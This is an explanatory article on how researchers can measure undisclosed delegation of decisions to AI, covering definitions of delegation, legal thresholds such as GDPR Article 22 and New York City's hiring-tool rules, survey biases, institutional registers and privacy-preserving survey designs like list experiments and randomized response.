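# Measuring how much real decision-making is quietly delegated to AI

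## What counts as delegating a decision to AI

A person delegates a decision to an AI system when they let its output settle a matter for which they remain formally responsible. Managers, officials and clinicians can do this with a general chatbot or with specialized software that scores, ranks or recommends, and many of them have reasons not to disclose it. Estimates of how common this is depend heavily on what researchers count as delegation. Two reasonable-sounding definitions can produce figures of 5% and 100% for the same office.

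A manager with one vacancy and two finalists pastes both files into a chatbot, asks which candidate to hire, and makes the offer to the one it names. She signs the letter, and nobody else knows how she chose. This counts as delegation because she would have hired the other finalist if the chatbot had named that person instead. If she had asked only for a summary of each file and then made up her own mind, she would have used AI without delegating the choice. If she had read the files, formed a preference and considered the chatbot's answer alongside a colleague's opinion, the answer would only have influenced her.

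The difference between influence and delegation is one of degree, and a simple quantity captures it. Call the candidates A and B, and write

I = P(she picks A | chatbot names A) − P(she picks A | chatbot names B)

with the files, the manager and the circumstances the same in both terms. If she would pick the same person whatever the chatbot's answer, I is 0. If the answer settles the matter, I is 1. Anything in between is influence. Records of how often she agrees with the chatbot cannot supply this number, because a manager who studies every file and happens to reach the same view will agree every time with I at zero.

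Most real delegation has limits. She would probably have balked at a candidate with no relevant experience, however warm the recommendation. But she had no view of her own on which of two plausible finalists to choose, so the chatbot's output determined her choice.

Company policy also requires a second person, the personnel director, to approve each hire, and the director would have approved either finalist. This is nominal review, meaning approval that a person would have given whatever the AI had recommended. The paperwork shows two people in the process, but neither of them made the decision.

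Delegation can be open, as when a bank tells its customers that software approves small loans. It is undisclosed when those entitled to know about it, such as a manager, a client, a regulator or the public, have not heard of it. Delegation can also be harmless. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, distinguishes deference from disempowerment. Under its definition, deferring to an AI disempowers people only if it leaves them with false beliefs, with value judgments that are not really theirs, or with actions that go against their own values. It helps to count delegated decisions before judging them.

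### Who keeps quiet, and toward whom

Workers do not tell their employers that they delegate decisions to AI. The manager may fear looking lazy or replaceable, or she may have broken a rule about putting personal files into outside software. In surveys, such motives lead to social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good. The direction of the bias depends on the firm. Staff at a firm that bans chatbots will understate all use. Staff at a firm that rewards AI adoption may well exaggerate their use but still conceal delegation, because "I let it choose" sounds worse than "I use it to work faster."

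Organizations do not tell the public when they delegate decisions to AI, and sometimes the rules let them stay vague. Most US federal agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses every year. But the White House Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies certify that they have uses based on commercial off-the-shelf products without listing each one, on the grounds that reporting every instance is impracticable. Each "high-impact" use still needs its own entry.

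New York City has a specific disclosure rule but has enforced it poorly. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023) requires an employer that screens candidates with certain software to publish the results of a recent bias audit and give notice at least ten business days before using the tool. *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that the New York State Comptroller audited the department's enforcement in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", citing the handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews. A missing notice on an employer's website is therefore weak evidence that the employer has no such tool. The department has since become stricter. A client alert from another law firm, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in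 New York City* (2026), advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools, which suggests that some companies have no such inventory.

The third silence can occur when an approver has stopped deciding without knowing it. A director who signs forty software-ranked shortlists a week can sincerely report that she reviews every one. In federal memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025, OMB counts the risks of using AI whether or not the people involved know how far it influenced the decision. The memorandum also covers cases in which nobody can readily see that a decision took place, as when an application "silently declines to take an action". Promising anonymity may encourage a frightened worker to speak openly, but it does not correct the answers of an approver who is honestly mistaken.

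Signatures and job titles will not show how much decision-making has passed to AI, because a person's name can stay on a decision long after the person has stopped making it. People who forecast human control over AI therefore want to measure it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that competition will push firms to hand authority to AI systems, so that people could lose influence through many small transfers rather than a single takeover. It calls for work to estimate how far this has gone.

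### People, tasks or decisions

A researcher has to choose what to count before choosing a method. One option is to count people, for example "the share of managers who have let a chatbot make a hiring decision". People are the easiest unit to ask about, but counting them treats a manager who delegated once the same as one who does it daily. If the question is whether someone has ever delegated, the share within a given group can only rise, and once it nears 100% it can no longer be used to track growth in delegation.

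Counting tasks, such as "screening applications" or "setting credit limits", suits an organization that wants to map where it uses software, but a single task can contain anywhere from one decision to a million. Counting decisions comes closest to the meaning of "delegation", but someone has to define where one decision ends and the next begins.

The measured rate of delegation depends on what counts as a decision. Suppose 200 people apply for a post, software rejects 190 of them, and the manager carefully reads the remaining ten files and hires one person. If we count hires, a human made the only decision and delegation is 0%, but if we count the outcome for each applicant, software settled 190 of 200 and delegation is 95%. New York City's rules are closer to the second approach. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection says that an employer that uses a tool only to screen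 résumés early in the process still needs an audit, even if people make the final choice.

Digital records have their own units, which may match none of these. Sharma and colleagues used the conversation as their unit. Among other things, they looked for conversations in which users handed the assistant moral judgments or value-laden decisions, and for conversations that could leave a user with distorted beliefs. Severe cases of the second kind were more common than severe cases of any other kind, but they still made up fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations.

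Nobody can convert such a rate into a share of people without knowing how the severe cases cluster among users. Suppose the rate were exactly 1 in 1,000 conversations and each user held 200 conversations a year. If severe cases fell at random, about 18% of users (1 − 0.999^200) would have at least one in a year. If they all came from a small group of users whose every conversation was severe, the share would be 0.1%.

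A transcript shows what the user asked for and what the assistant replied, but usually not what the user then did. For this reason, Sharma and colleagues mainly measure disempowerment "potential", though they did find some users who reported sending messages the assistant had drafted and regretting it afterwards. The hiring manager's chat log would likewise contain her question and the chatbot's answer, but not the offer letter.

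### Out of how many

The result depends as much on the denominator as on the numerator. Suppose the manager makes 1,000 decisions in a year, consults a chatbot on 100 of them and lets it decide 50. She has delegated 5% of all her decisions, or 50% of those on which she consulted AI. The first figure helps measure how much of the firm's conduct still passes through human judgment, and the second how often she defers to the chatbot when she consults it. If a headline omits the denominator, readers may mistake one figure for the other.

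Few offices keep a list of all their decisions, but software automatically records every consultation, so researchers tend to use the narrower base of recorded consultations. A study of one provider's consumer conversations, like the Claude study, leaves out every decision people made without that product, including those they made with a competitor's.

Public inventories have different gaps. A federal "use case" may be a tool that an office opens twice a year or one that processes claims all day. The Department of Defense and the intelligence community are exempt from the federal inventory, so its totals omit some of the highest-stakes decisions. The statutory definition of an AI system, which OMB repeats, also excludes common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors. That exclusion made sense when the embedded AI corrected spelling, but it makes less sense for a word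 processor that can draft a whole assessment, including the recommendation.

The denominator should include only decisions that some person is responsible for, because delegation presupposes such a person. A junk-mail filter sorts thousands of messages, and in most offices no one is formally responsible for any of those choices. New York City's hiring law explicitly excludes junk-mail filters. If researchers counted each message a filter sorts, these events would far outnumber all other decisions, and measured delegation would approach 100% in any office with email.

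### How much influence is enough

Lawmakers have also had to draw a line between influence and delegation, because duties to notify, audit or offer an appeal depend on it. Three of their tests are now in force, and they draw the line in different places.

The oldest is in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 protects people against any decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. It allows exceptions when a contract requires such a decision, the law authorizes it, or the person explicitly consents. Read literally, "solely" makes the test easy to escape, because it would exclude any decision where an employee glances at the output and clicks a button.

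The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) closed part of that gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case. A woman was refused a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA passed negative information about her to the lender. When she asked what SCHUFA held on her, it told her the score and broadly how it calculates scores, but withheld the rest as a trade secret and said that its clients made the actual decisions. The court noted that SCHUFA would then owe her no explanation, because it had decided nothing, and that the lender could not give her one, because it generally does not have the information. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the third party that receives it "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to contract with the person.

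The German court that referred the case had found that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, an insufficient score leads to refusal "in almost all cases". According to a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for constitutional law, this factual finding turns the score into a decision. This reasoning is attractive for anyone who wants to measure delegation, because it replaces the formal question of who signed with an empirical one about what follows from the output.

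It is still a rough measure. The finding covers only low scores, and a bank might refuse nearly everyone with a low score and still think hard about everyone else. Nobody put a number on "almost all". The frequency is also a rate of agreement, so it has the weakness described earlier. A bank whose own underwriters would have refused the same people on the same facts would show an equally high figure, even though I would be close to zero. The ruling also moves the decision from the bank to the agency. If five banks receive one score and all refuse, it is unclear whether a researcher should record one delegated decision or five.

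Article 22 may still change. The European Commission proposed amending it in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus package. By March 2026 the change appeared to have been dropped from a draft compromise among the member states, according to the digital-rights network EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The member states agreed their common position on October 21, 2026, as announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). A day later, White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that talks on a final text still had to wait for the European Parliament to settle its own position. No amendment had passed at that point.

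US federal guidance has a lower bar. OMB classes AI as high-impact when its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. This wording allows a decision to have more than one principal basis. OMB's memorandum states that the label can apply with or without human oversight. AI can contribute to a sensitive decision and stay outside the class if its output is not a principal basis for the result. The memorandum does not explain how to judge this, and agencies decide for themselves. Some uses, including hiring for federal jobs, are presumed to be high-impact, and an official who thinks the label does not fit one of them must say so in writing.

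Suppose a federal manager uses an off-the-shelf chatbot to tidy her memos. Under the reporting rules, a general certification covers that use. Once she lets the chatbot pick between finalists, the use is presumptively high-impact and needs its own entry in the inventory. But someone has to report the change, and the manager, who is best placed to do so, has kept quiet about it.

New York City's hiring rules are the most explicit of the three. The law applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Under the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's rules, a tool does this only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives its output more weight than any other criterion, or uses its output to overrule a conclusion reached by other means, including human judgment. The output can be a score, a category, a ranking or a recommendation.

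The clause about weights can give strange results, even though it looks precise. An employer that gives the software 24% of the weight and four other criteria 19% each is covered, because the software outweighs each of the others. Yet the clause does not apply if the software and an interview get 50% each, since the software then does not outweigh the interview.

A factor's weight on a scoring sheet can also differ from its influence on the decision. Suppose the interview counts for 80% and the software for 20%, and both finalists get 4 out of 5 in the interview. If the software gives one of them 5 and the other 3, the totals are 4.2 and 3.8. The software's score has decided the winner, even though its weight is well below the legal threshold. This would happen often in shortlists of strong candidates with similar interview scores.

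The manager with the chatbot relied only on its recommendation, which is the clearest case under New York City's rules if a general chatbot counts as the kind of tool they describe. Candidates living in the city would then have been entitled to notice, so her delegation would be undisclosed in the legal sense as well as the ordinary one. In a federal agency, the chatbot's output would certainly count as a principal basis for her decision. Under Article 22, she could argue that a human read the answer and signed the letter. The SCHUFA ruling weakens that defense, but it concerned three separate parties, with one company passing the score to another, and it remains unclear how far its reasoning applies to a manager using a chatbot within a single firm.

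These differences would change the reported statistics. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 decisions, the AI's output was the only factor in 100, the main factor in another 150, and a lesser factor in another 250. A researcher who follows the literal "solely" reports 10%. One who asks whether the output weighed most, the test in one of New York's clauses, reports 25%, and one who asks whether AI played any part reports 50%. Answers to a survey question about whether people "rely on" AI will mix the three definitions in unknown proportions.

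### Weighting by stakes

A plain count treats the choice of a meeting room like the choice of a surgeon. All three legal tests avoid this by adding a condition about consequences to the condition about influence: a significant effect on the person, an effect on rights or safety, a hiring or promotion decision. A researcher can do the same with more gradation by giving each decision a weight w for its stakes and marking it d = 1 if someone delegated it and d = 0 if not. The weighted share is

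D = sum(w·d) / sum(w)

Suppose an office makes 900 routine decisions, each with weight 1, and 100 consequential ones, each with weight 20. Staff delegate 40% of the routine decisions, which is 360, and 5% of the consequential ones, which is 5. The plain share is 365 out of 1,000, or 36.5%. The weighted share is (360 + 5 × 20) / (900 + 100 × 20) = 460 / 2,900, or 15.9%.

If staff in a second office have the opposite habits, delegating 5% of the routine decisions and 40% of the consequential ones, the plain share falls to 8.5% while the weighted share rises to 29.1%. Someone who looked only at the plain share would conclude that the second office had kept much more control over its decisions.

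The weights are the weak point because no instrument measures them. An analyst could defensibly base them on the money at stake, the number of people affected or the difficulty of undoing a mistake, and each would give different weights. In the first office, a weight of 5 for consequential decisions gives a D of 27.5%, and a weight of 100 gives 7.9%. D always falls between the two underlying rates, 5% and 40%, but the analyst can move it considerably within that range by choosing different weights. Counting only the decisions on a legal list of high-impact uses is the same as giving them a weight of 1 and all others a weight of 0. If the list matches the 100 consequential decisions, D is exactly 5%. It is safest to publish the rate for each class of decision alongside D, so that readers who disagree with the weights can apply their own.

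None of these figures gives the share of people who delegate. Suppose 50 people work in the first office, each making 18 routine decisions and 2 consequential ones. The 360 delegated routine decisions could all come from 20 people who delegate every routine decision they face. If the 5 delegated consequential decisions came from the same group, 40% of the staff have delegated. If delegation is spread evenly, practically everyone has done it at least once, and a survey asking whether people had ever delegated a decision would report nearly 100% if they answered honestly.

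## Asking directly: surveys, firm reports and public registers

The easiest way to learn whether people use AI at work is to ask them. In the United States, surveys of workers and firms gave very different answers for about two years. Between 35% and 40% of workers said they used AI on the job, but only 5% to 7% of businesses reported using it in the government's main survey of firms. One possible explanation was that workers were using AI without their employers' knowledge, in which case the difference between the two figures would be a crude measure of secret use.

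In the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and three other economists explain that most of the difference comes from the questions. Until October 2025, the US Census Bureau asked each firm whether it had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". A furniture maker whose marketing staff wrote every advertisement with a chatbot could truthfully answer no. European statistical offices ask whether firms use any of eight listed AI technologies for any business purpose. Among EU firms that use AI, about 21% use it in production, compared with 35% in marketing and sales and 31% in organizing business processes.

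In November 2025 the Census Bureau changed the wording of its survey question to "any of its business functions". The share of firms reporting AI use immediately rose from about 10% to 17%, far too fast to reflect a real change in what firms were doing.

Much of the gap remains. In Europe, about five times as many firms use AI for any purpose as use it in production. When the St. Louis Fed economists applied that pattern to American figures from early 2025, they estimated that 34% of firms used AI, twice the share the new question later found. They suspect that a single general question brings fewer uses to mind than a list of eight technologies, and two special Census supplements with fuller questions did find higher rates. But the projection also depends on American firms spreading AI across their departments as European firms do. Some of the remaining gap may well be AI use that the person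 filling in the form didn't know about, but these surveys cannot show how much.

The two American figures also count different things, firms in one case and workers in the other, so they can differ even if nobody is hiding their use of AI. Suppose a town has ten firms of 500 people and ninety firms of ten people. If only the ten large firms use AI, and 40% of their staff work with it, then 10% of the town's firms use AI and 34% of its workers do.

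Surveys of firms also disagree, for similar reasons. *Firm Data on AI* (2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia, reports that 69% of firms use AI. The Census Bureau's figure is about 18%, according to the Federal Reserve's comparison of US surveys (2026). The St. Louis Fed economists attribute much of the higher figure to how the executives' answers were weighted. The share of workers who use AI has risen to about 43%, according to the Richmond Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption* (2026).

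All of these questions are about use, so a manager who asks a chatbot to summarize two candidates' files answers yes, and so does one who lets it choose the candidate.

### Where German employees got their tools

The German survey in *Low Barriers, High Stakes* (Arntz, Baum and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to showing who knows about workers' AI use, because it asked employees whether their employer had introduced the AI tool that mattered most in their work. The researchers sampled 98,049 employees and completed 9,835 interviews between July and December 2024, about three-quarters of them online and the rest by telephone. Employers took no part in the interviews. The researchers also gave respondents a definition of AI and asked how often they used several kinds of AI tool.

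About 64% of employees used AI at least occasionally, and 20% used it often or always. Around a third of users said their employer had introduced their main tool. Of these, 45% were frequent users, compared with 23% of those who had found their main tool themselves.

The other two-thirds of users, about 43% of all employees, are "informal" users, which in this study means only that their employer did not supply the main tool. A clerk who tells her whole department that she translates letters with DeepL would count as one. Arntz and colleagues say that such use happens "potentially" without the employer's knowledge, but they did not ask whether employers knew.

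The category also leaves out some hidden use. An employee whose firm supplies a chatbot counts as a formal user even if she pastes personnel files into a private account, or lets the official chatbot choose whom to hire and tells no one. So the 43% figure is neither an estimate of hidden use nor an upper limit on it.

The German figures suggest that firms asked about AI mostly report the software they bought. A third of 64% is about 21%, so roughly one employee in five mainly used an AI tool that their employer had introduced. That is within the 10% to 27% range that surveys of German firms give for AI adoption. The comparison is only rough because, as in the town above, one figure counts workers and the other counts firms.

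About nine in ten of the people sampled did not complete an interview. Arntz and colleagues weighted the answers to match the workforce by skill level, age and firm size, which helps only if people who refused resemble people who agreed within each of those groups. People who break a company ban on chatbots, for example, may not want to spend half an hour answering questions about technology at work. The sample also includes only people who already had jobs in mid-2021. The researchers' definition of AI includes voice assistants and warehouse robots, most of which have little to do with decisions.

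### Reasons to say less

People who keep quiet about using AI at work have some reason to. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, ran four preregistered experiments with more than 4,400 participants. Dolan (2025), in *People who use AI may pay a social price*, describes the designs. In one, 497 people imagined doing a work task with either a generative AI tool or an ordinary dashboard. Those who imagined using AI expected managers and coworkers to think them lazier, more replaceable and less competent, and said they would be less likely to tell others how they had done the task. In another, 1,215 people read short descriptions of employees who had help from AI, from another person, or from no one. They rated the AI users lazier and less competent than both other groups, whatever the employee's age, gender or job.

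The penalty depends on who is judging and on the kind of work. Reif and her colleagues had 1,718 people play hiring managers, whose pay depended on how well their chosen candidate performed. Those who did not use AI tended to choose candidates who did not use it either, while frequent users tended to prefer candidates who used it daily. In the last experiment, with 1,006 people, the penalty disappeared when the job was a digital task well suited to AI, such as writing personalized emails, and AI users came out slightly ahead. An employee could therefore reasonably hide her AI use from one boss and tell another about it.

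*Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) summarizes 13 experiments in which Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona tested how disclosing AI use affects trust. The experiments had more than 5,000 participants. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor graded with AI. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Adding that a human had checked the output did not remove the effect. Trust fell most when somebody else revealed the AI use.

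That last finding favors confession only if exposure is likely enough. Suppose a worker would lose 20% of her colleagues' trust by owning up and 30% by being exposed. Silence is then the better choice as long as she thinks the chance of exposure is below two-thirds. A manager alone with a chatbot and two files has a close to zero chance of being exposed.

*How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, a newer paper by Schilke and Reimann, comes closer to decisions about people. In one study, 94 participants read a letter from a managing director dismissing one of their imagined coworkers. Half also learned that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT, and they trusted him less than the others did, with an average rating of 2.38 against 2.81. The standardized difference, d, was 0.46, usually considered a medium effect. But with so few participants, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.05 to 0.87,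 so the true effect could be anywhere from tiny to large.

In the same paper, participants considered an acquaintance who used ChatGPT for hiring decisions. Those with concerns explained them in writing, and one complained that "she is not paying attention herself to all of the candidates". This is an objection to delegation, and it wouldn't apply if she had only used the chatbot to polish her rejection letters. It is reasonable to guess that admitting delegation is judged more harshly than admitting use, but most of these experiments tested only admissions of use.

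Other studies have had mixed results. Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden penalty of using AI at work*, found that reviewers rated an engineer's competence 9% lower for identical code when they believed AI had helped with it. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a study of news readers, found that some disclosures did not reduce trust.

These experiments establish a motive for under-reporting, but they don't measure how much people under-report in surveys. Participants were mostly judging strangers, and the penalty they imposed is one that a worker could face from a boss or a client, but not from a researcher who promises confidentiality.

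### Reasons to say more

Workers have the opposite motive, to exaggerate their AI use, where employers demand it, count it in performance reviews or talk about it constantly. Direct evidence of exaggeration is scarce, but a large Danish study shows how hard it would be to notice. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*) surveyed 25,000 workers in eleven occupations highly exposed to chatbots, such as accounting, teaching and software development. About 40% of workers said they had used a chatbot at work where employers neither encouraged it nor offered tools or training. The share was almost twice as high where employers had taken some initiative, and 93% where they combined encouragement, a company chatbot and training.

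Much of that difference is surely real, since tools and training make chatbots easier to use. But encouragement also changes what people are willing to say. Let T be the true share of users, h the share of users who deny it, and e the share of non-users who claim to use AI. The reported share is then

R = T(1 − h) + (1 − T)e

Suppose 60% of workers use chatbots in each of two workplaces. In the first, the boss disapproves of chatbots, so a third of users deny using them and no non-users claim to, which makes reported use (R) 40%. In the second, the boss is an enthusiast, so every user admits it and half of the non-users claim to use them too, which makes R 80%. Reported use is twice as high in the second workplace, though actual use is the same.

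Misreporting on that scale is unlikely in Denmark, where the invitations came from the national statistics office rather than employers. Smaller amounts of misreporting would still distort the comparison. A bigger sample would not help, because the survey provides only one number, R, for an equation with three unknowns.

Trends have the same problem. *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026) found that the share of frequent users in a Gallup panel of more than 30,000 US employees rose from under 10% in 2023 to over 27% in early 2026. Over those years AI also became more ordinary and, in many offices, more welcome. If h fell or e rose during that time, part of the increase comes from a change in candor or boasting. Frequent use almost certainly grew, but how fast it grew is uncertain.

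### How workers conceal it

Interviews show better than surveys how workers conceal their use of AI and how they see that concealment. Xia, Constantinides and colleagues (2026), in *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It*, interviewed 19 knowledge workers who used generative AI at least weekly. These workers edited signs of AI out of their work, and some were proud of doing so. To them, a text that no one could recognize as AI-assisted showed that they knew their field well enough to correct the AI.

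A person who uses AI but feels she has earned the result may not think she is hiding anything, so she could tell a survey in good faith that she doesn't conceal her AI use. Xia and colleagues also excluded people whose employers banned these tools. That was sensible for a study of how people learn to use them, but it removed the workers with the most reason to hide their use.

A much larger set of interviews shows which things people mind concealing. In *The Fabricated Front*, Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra (2026) analyzed 1,250 short interviews about AI at work that Anthropic had conducted with an AI interviewer. They used a language model to classify what each worker said about five things AI can obscure, including whose voice a text is in, who can answer for it, how much effort went into it and whether its author was unsure.

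Workers often took care over the first two, for instance by rewriting a draft until it sounded like them or checking every citation. They were far less careful about the rest. Where effort came up, 82% of workers were hiding it or letting AI hide it, and where uncertainty came up, 93% were. One software developer had AI do all the work on a project while appearing to lead it.

These percentages are less dramatic than they look. Uncertainty came up in only 30% of the interviews, so the 93% amounts to about 28% of all the workers. The researchers also counted people who let AI obscure something, even if they didn't mean to deceive anyone. Still, the pattern suggests that people are guarded about authorship ("Did AI write this?") and may answer more frankly about effort. Delegating a decision involves both. The manager who let a chatbot choose between two finalists saved herself the effort of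 choosing, and she cannot explain the choice if asked.

### Polls from companies with something to sell

Software, training and recruitment companies publish many figures on hidden AI use, and some are cited in academic papers. Xia and colleagues, for example, cite a 2024 report by Microsoft and LinkedIn for the claims that about 78% of knowledge workers bring their own AI tools to work and that 53% of employees do not disclose their AI use to their employers. The first figure describes informal use of the kind found in Germany. The second is hard to interpret unless we know whether it is a share of all employees or only of those who use AI, since an employee who never uses AI has nothing to disclose. If 40% of employees use AI and 53% of those users do not disclose it, hidden users make up 21% of the workforce, well under half the reported 53%.

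Question wording is another problem. *The Hidden Culture Issue Slowing AI Adoption*, from the career-services company INTOO, reports that 25% of employees "would not feel comfortable telling others" if they used AI for a task. People who have never used a chatbot can agree with that, and so can people who felt uncomfortable but told their boss anyway. The article nevertheless goes on to describe "silent AI usage" happening quietly in many organizations. Mentioning discomfort or secrecy in a question also hints at the answer the pollster wants.

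Commercial polls usually rely on online panels, whose members signed up to take surveys and are probably more at ease with software than the average worker. The German and Danish researchers instead started from lists of employees and could report how many people they had approached. Commercial pollsters also often ask whether someone has "ever" hidden AI use, and "ever" questions have the drawback noted earlier.

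A study with a commercial sponsor can still be useful. Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring* describes an experiment in which 961 US knowledge workers all judged the same email. This is a sounder design than an opinion poll, and the conclusion, that people who are candid about using AI get labeled lazy, agrees with Reif and her colleagues. But Atlassian sells workplace software and advises leaders to use AI visibly. Polls like these are useful for finding out what to ask, but their percentages should not go into an estimate.

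### What organizations report about themselves

Institutions ought to be easier to count than individuals, since they buy software under contract and keep records of it. The Dutch government tried to make its own use of AI visible with a public Algorithm Register. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organizations to list every AI system they were using or had used, and all 70 replied. *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024) reports 433 systems, of which 5% were in the register.

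DataGuidance's *Netherlands: Court of Audit publishes report on AI in central government* points out that the organizations did not have to register every system. In addition, 167 of the 433 systems were still experiments, so the 5% is not a compliance rate. The full Dutch report, the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid*, puts the number in actual use at 120. Five percent of 433 is about 22 systems. Even if all 22 were in use, the register would have shown the public 18% of the AI systems the government was using.

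The organizations also assess the risk of their own systems, and rated most of them "minimal risk". The Netherlands Court of Audit saw an incentive to choose that label, because most of the requirements don't apply to systems that have it. Some of the ratings are no doubt correct, since about two-thirds of the systems are used for internal processes such as turning speech into text. In August 2025 the Dutch cabinet acknowledged that registration was still not making enough progress, according to Privacy Web (2025).

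The longer list is also incomplete. The auditors relied on what the organizations told them, as the Algemene Rekenkamer (2024) states in a presentation of the study, and they left out military and national security systems. They also left out civil servants who use ChatGPT on their own initiative, NL Times (2024) reported. The audit is a good check on the register, since it found 433 systems where the register listed about 22, but neither covers informal delegation, such as an official letting a chatbot decide a permit application.

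Private employers can avoid disclosure even more easily. In the first six months after New York City's hiring-tool law took effect in July 2023, only nineteen of the bias audits it requires appeared, according to research cited in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024). The number is hard to interpret because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, under the tests of weight and reliance described earlier. An employer without a published audit may not use such a tool, may consider its tool exempt, or may be breaking the law.

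The state audit that called the city's enforcement "ineffective" found that inspectors had trouble telling these cases apart. The auditors examined 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance where the city had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The State Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says the city struggled particularly when employers had not disclosed their use of AI or posted an audit. Without a published notice, an inspector has nothing to check for accuracy. The 17 possible violations don't show how common non-compliance is among all of the city's employers.

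New York's city government likewise relies on its own agencies to disclose which AI tools they use, a state audit found in August 2026 (City & State, 2026). A city spokesperson replied that the latest annual report had documented a record number of tools. The formula for R applies to agencies as well as to workers, so a record could mean that agencies are using more AI or that they have become better at disclosing it.

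### Asking about the last decision

A survey can do better than "Do you use AI?" by asking about one real decision. For managers, the questions might run as follows:

1. What was the last decision you signed or approved about another person, such as a hire, a grade, a loan or a claim, and when was it?
2. Before you settled it, did you see a summary, score, ranking, draft or recommendation from any software, including a chatbot or a feature inside another program?
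3. Had you already made up your mind when you saw it?
4. If it had pointed to a different outcome, what would you have decided?
5. Who else knows that you consulted it?
6. About how many decisions of this kind did you make in the past month?

The second question includes a list because the Census Bureau's experience showed that people forget or exclude uses nobody has named. The third and fourth separate influence from delegation, which no question about use can do. The fifth asks who knows, so that a researcher can compare the answer with who was entitled to know. The German survey has no such question, so researchers can't tell from it whether informal users were using AI openly or secretly.

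Asking about the last decision also avoids the word "ever". Suppose 100 managers all use chatbots for their emails. Eighty of them make two decisions a month and settle every one themselves. The other 20 make 40 a month and let a chatbot settle half. All 100 would answer yes to "Do you use AI?", and 20% would answer yes to "Have you ever let AI make a decision for you?" Asked about their last decision, about ten, or 10%, would describe one that the chatbot settled. If the researcher then weights each answer by the number of decisions the manager makes a month (question 6), the result is 400 delegated decisions out of 960, or 42%, which is the true share.

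The method needs a fairly large sample, because each person contributes a single decision and a few busy managers receive most of the statistical weight. The fourth question also cannot correct the answers of approvers who, like the personnel director, no longer decide but haven't noticed.

More precise questions also give people more reason to lie. The manager who let the chatbot choose can truthfully answer yes to "Do you use AI?" without revealing that she did so. To answer the fourth question truthfully, she has to admit that she would have hired whichever finalist the chatbot named.

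## Survey designs that hide each person's answer

A manager who denies delegating a decision to AI when asked directly may admit it if nobody can trace the answer to her. Since the 1960s, statisticians have developed survey designs that let researchers estimate how common a behavior is in a group without learning who did it. Researchers have used them to study drug use, tax evasion and cheating. But these designs give much less precise estimates than direct questions do, and in studies where researchers knew the truth, they often did no better than asking directly.

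### The list experiment

In a list experiment, people say how many statements on a list are true of them, but not which ones. Suppose a researcher has recruited managers who each made a decision about another person last week. She splits them at random into two groups and asks one group how many of these four statements are true of that decision:

- I made it before Thursday.
- I settled it within an hour of opening the file.
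- I talked it over with a colleague first.
- I asked a lawyer about it.

The other group sees the same four statements and one more, in a random position:

- I chose what an AI tool recommended, and I would have chosen differently if the tool had.

A manager in the second group who answers "two" may have let the tool decide, or she may have settled the matter on a Tuesday after talking to a colleague. Nobody can tell which. But random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so the researcher can attribute a difference between their average counts to the added statement. Each manager who delegated raises the second group's total by one, and the others leave it unchanged. If the averages are 1.8 and 1.9, about 10% of the managers delegated. As a formula:

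share who delegated = average count with the added statement − average count without it

*The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025), a review of ways to get honest answers, sets out two conditions for this to work. The added statement must not change how people answer the others, and people must count it if, and only if, it is true of them. A manager who sees the words "AI tool", becomes suspicious and answers "zero" breaks both conditions.

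The list also fails to hide the answer of anyone who finds all five statements true, because answering "five" reveals that the sensitive statement is true. This is unlikely with the sample list, because few managers ask a lawyer about a decision, and those who make one within an hour have seldom talked it over first.

### Spinners and birthdays

The statistician Stanley Warner proposed another design, randomized response, in 1965. *Do they really wash their hands?*, a study of hygiene during the COVID-19 pandemic, explains it using the example of students who use cheat sheets, but it works the same way for managers. The manager spins a spinner that the interviewer cannot see. With probability p it points to "I let an AI tool make my last decision", and otherwise to "I did not let an AI tool make my last decision". She tells the interviewer whether the statement is true, but not which statement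 it was.

Let π be the true share of managers who delegated and λ the share who say yes. Those who delegated say yes when the spinner picks the first statement, and the rest say yes when it picks the second, so

λ = pπ + (1 − p)(1 − π)

Solving for π gives the estimator:

π = (λ + p − 1) / (2p − 1)

If p is 0.75 and 30% of managers say yes, the estimate is 0.05 / 0.5, or 10%. The spinner must favor one of the statements, because at p = 0.5 half of all managers would say yes whatever they had done, and the answers would carry no information.

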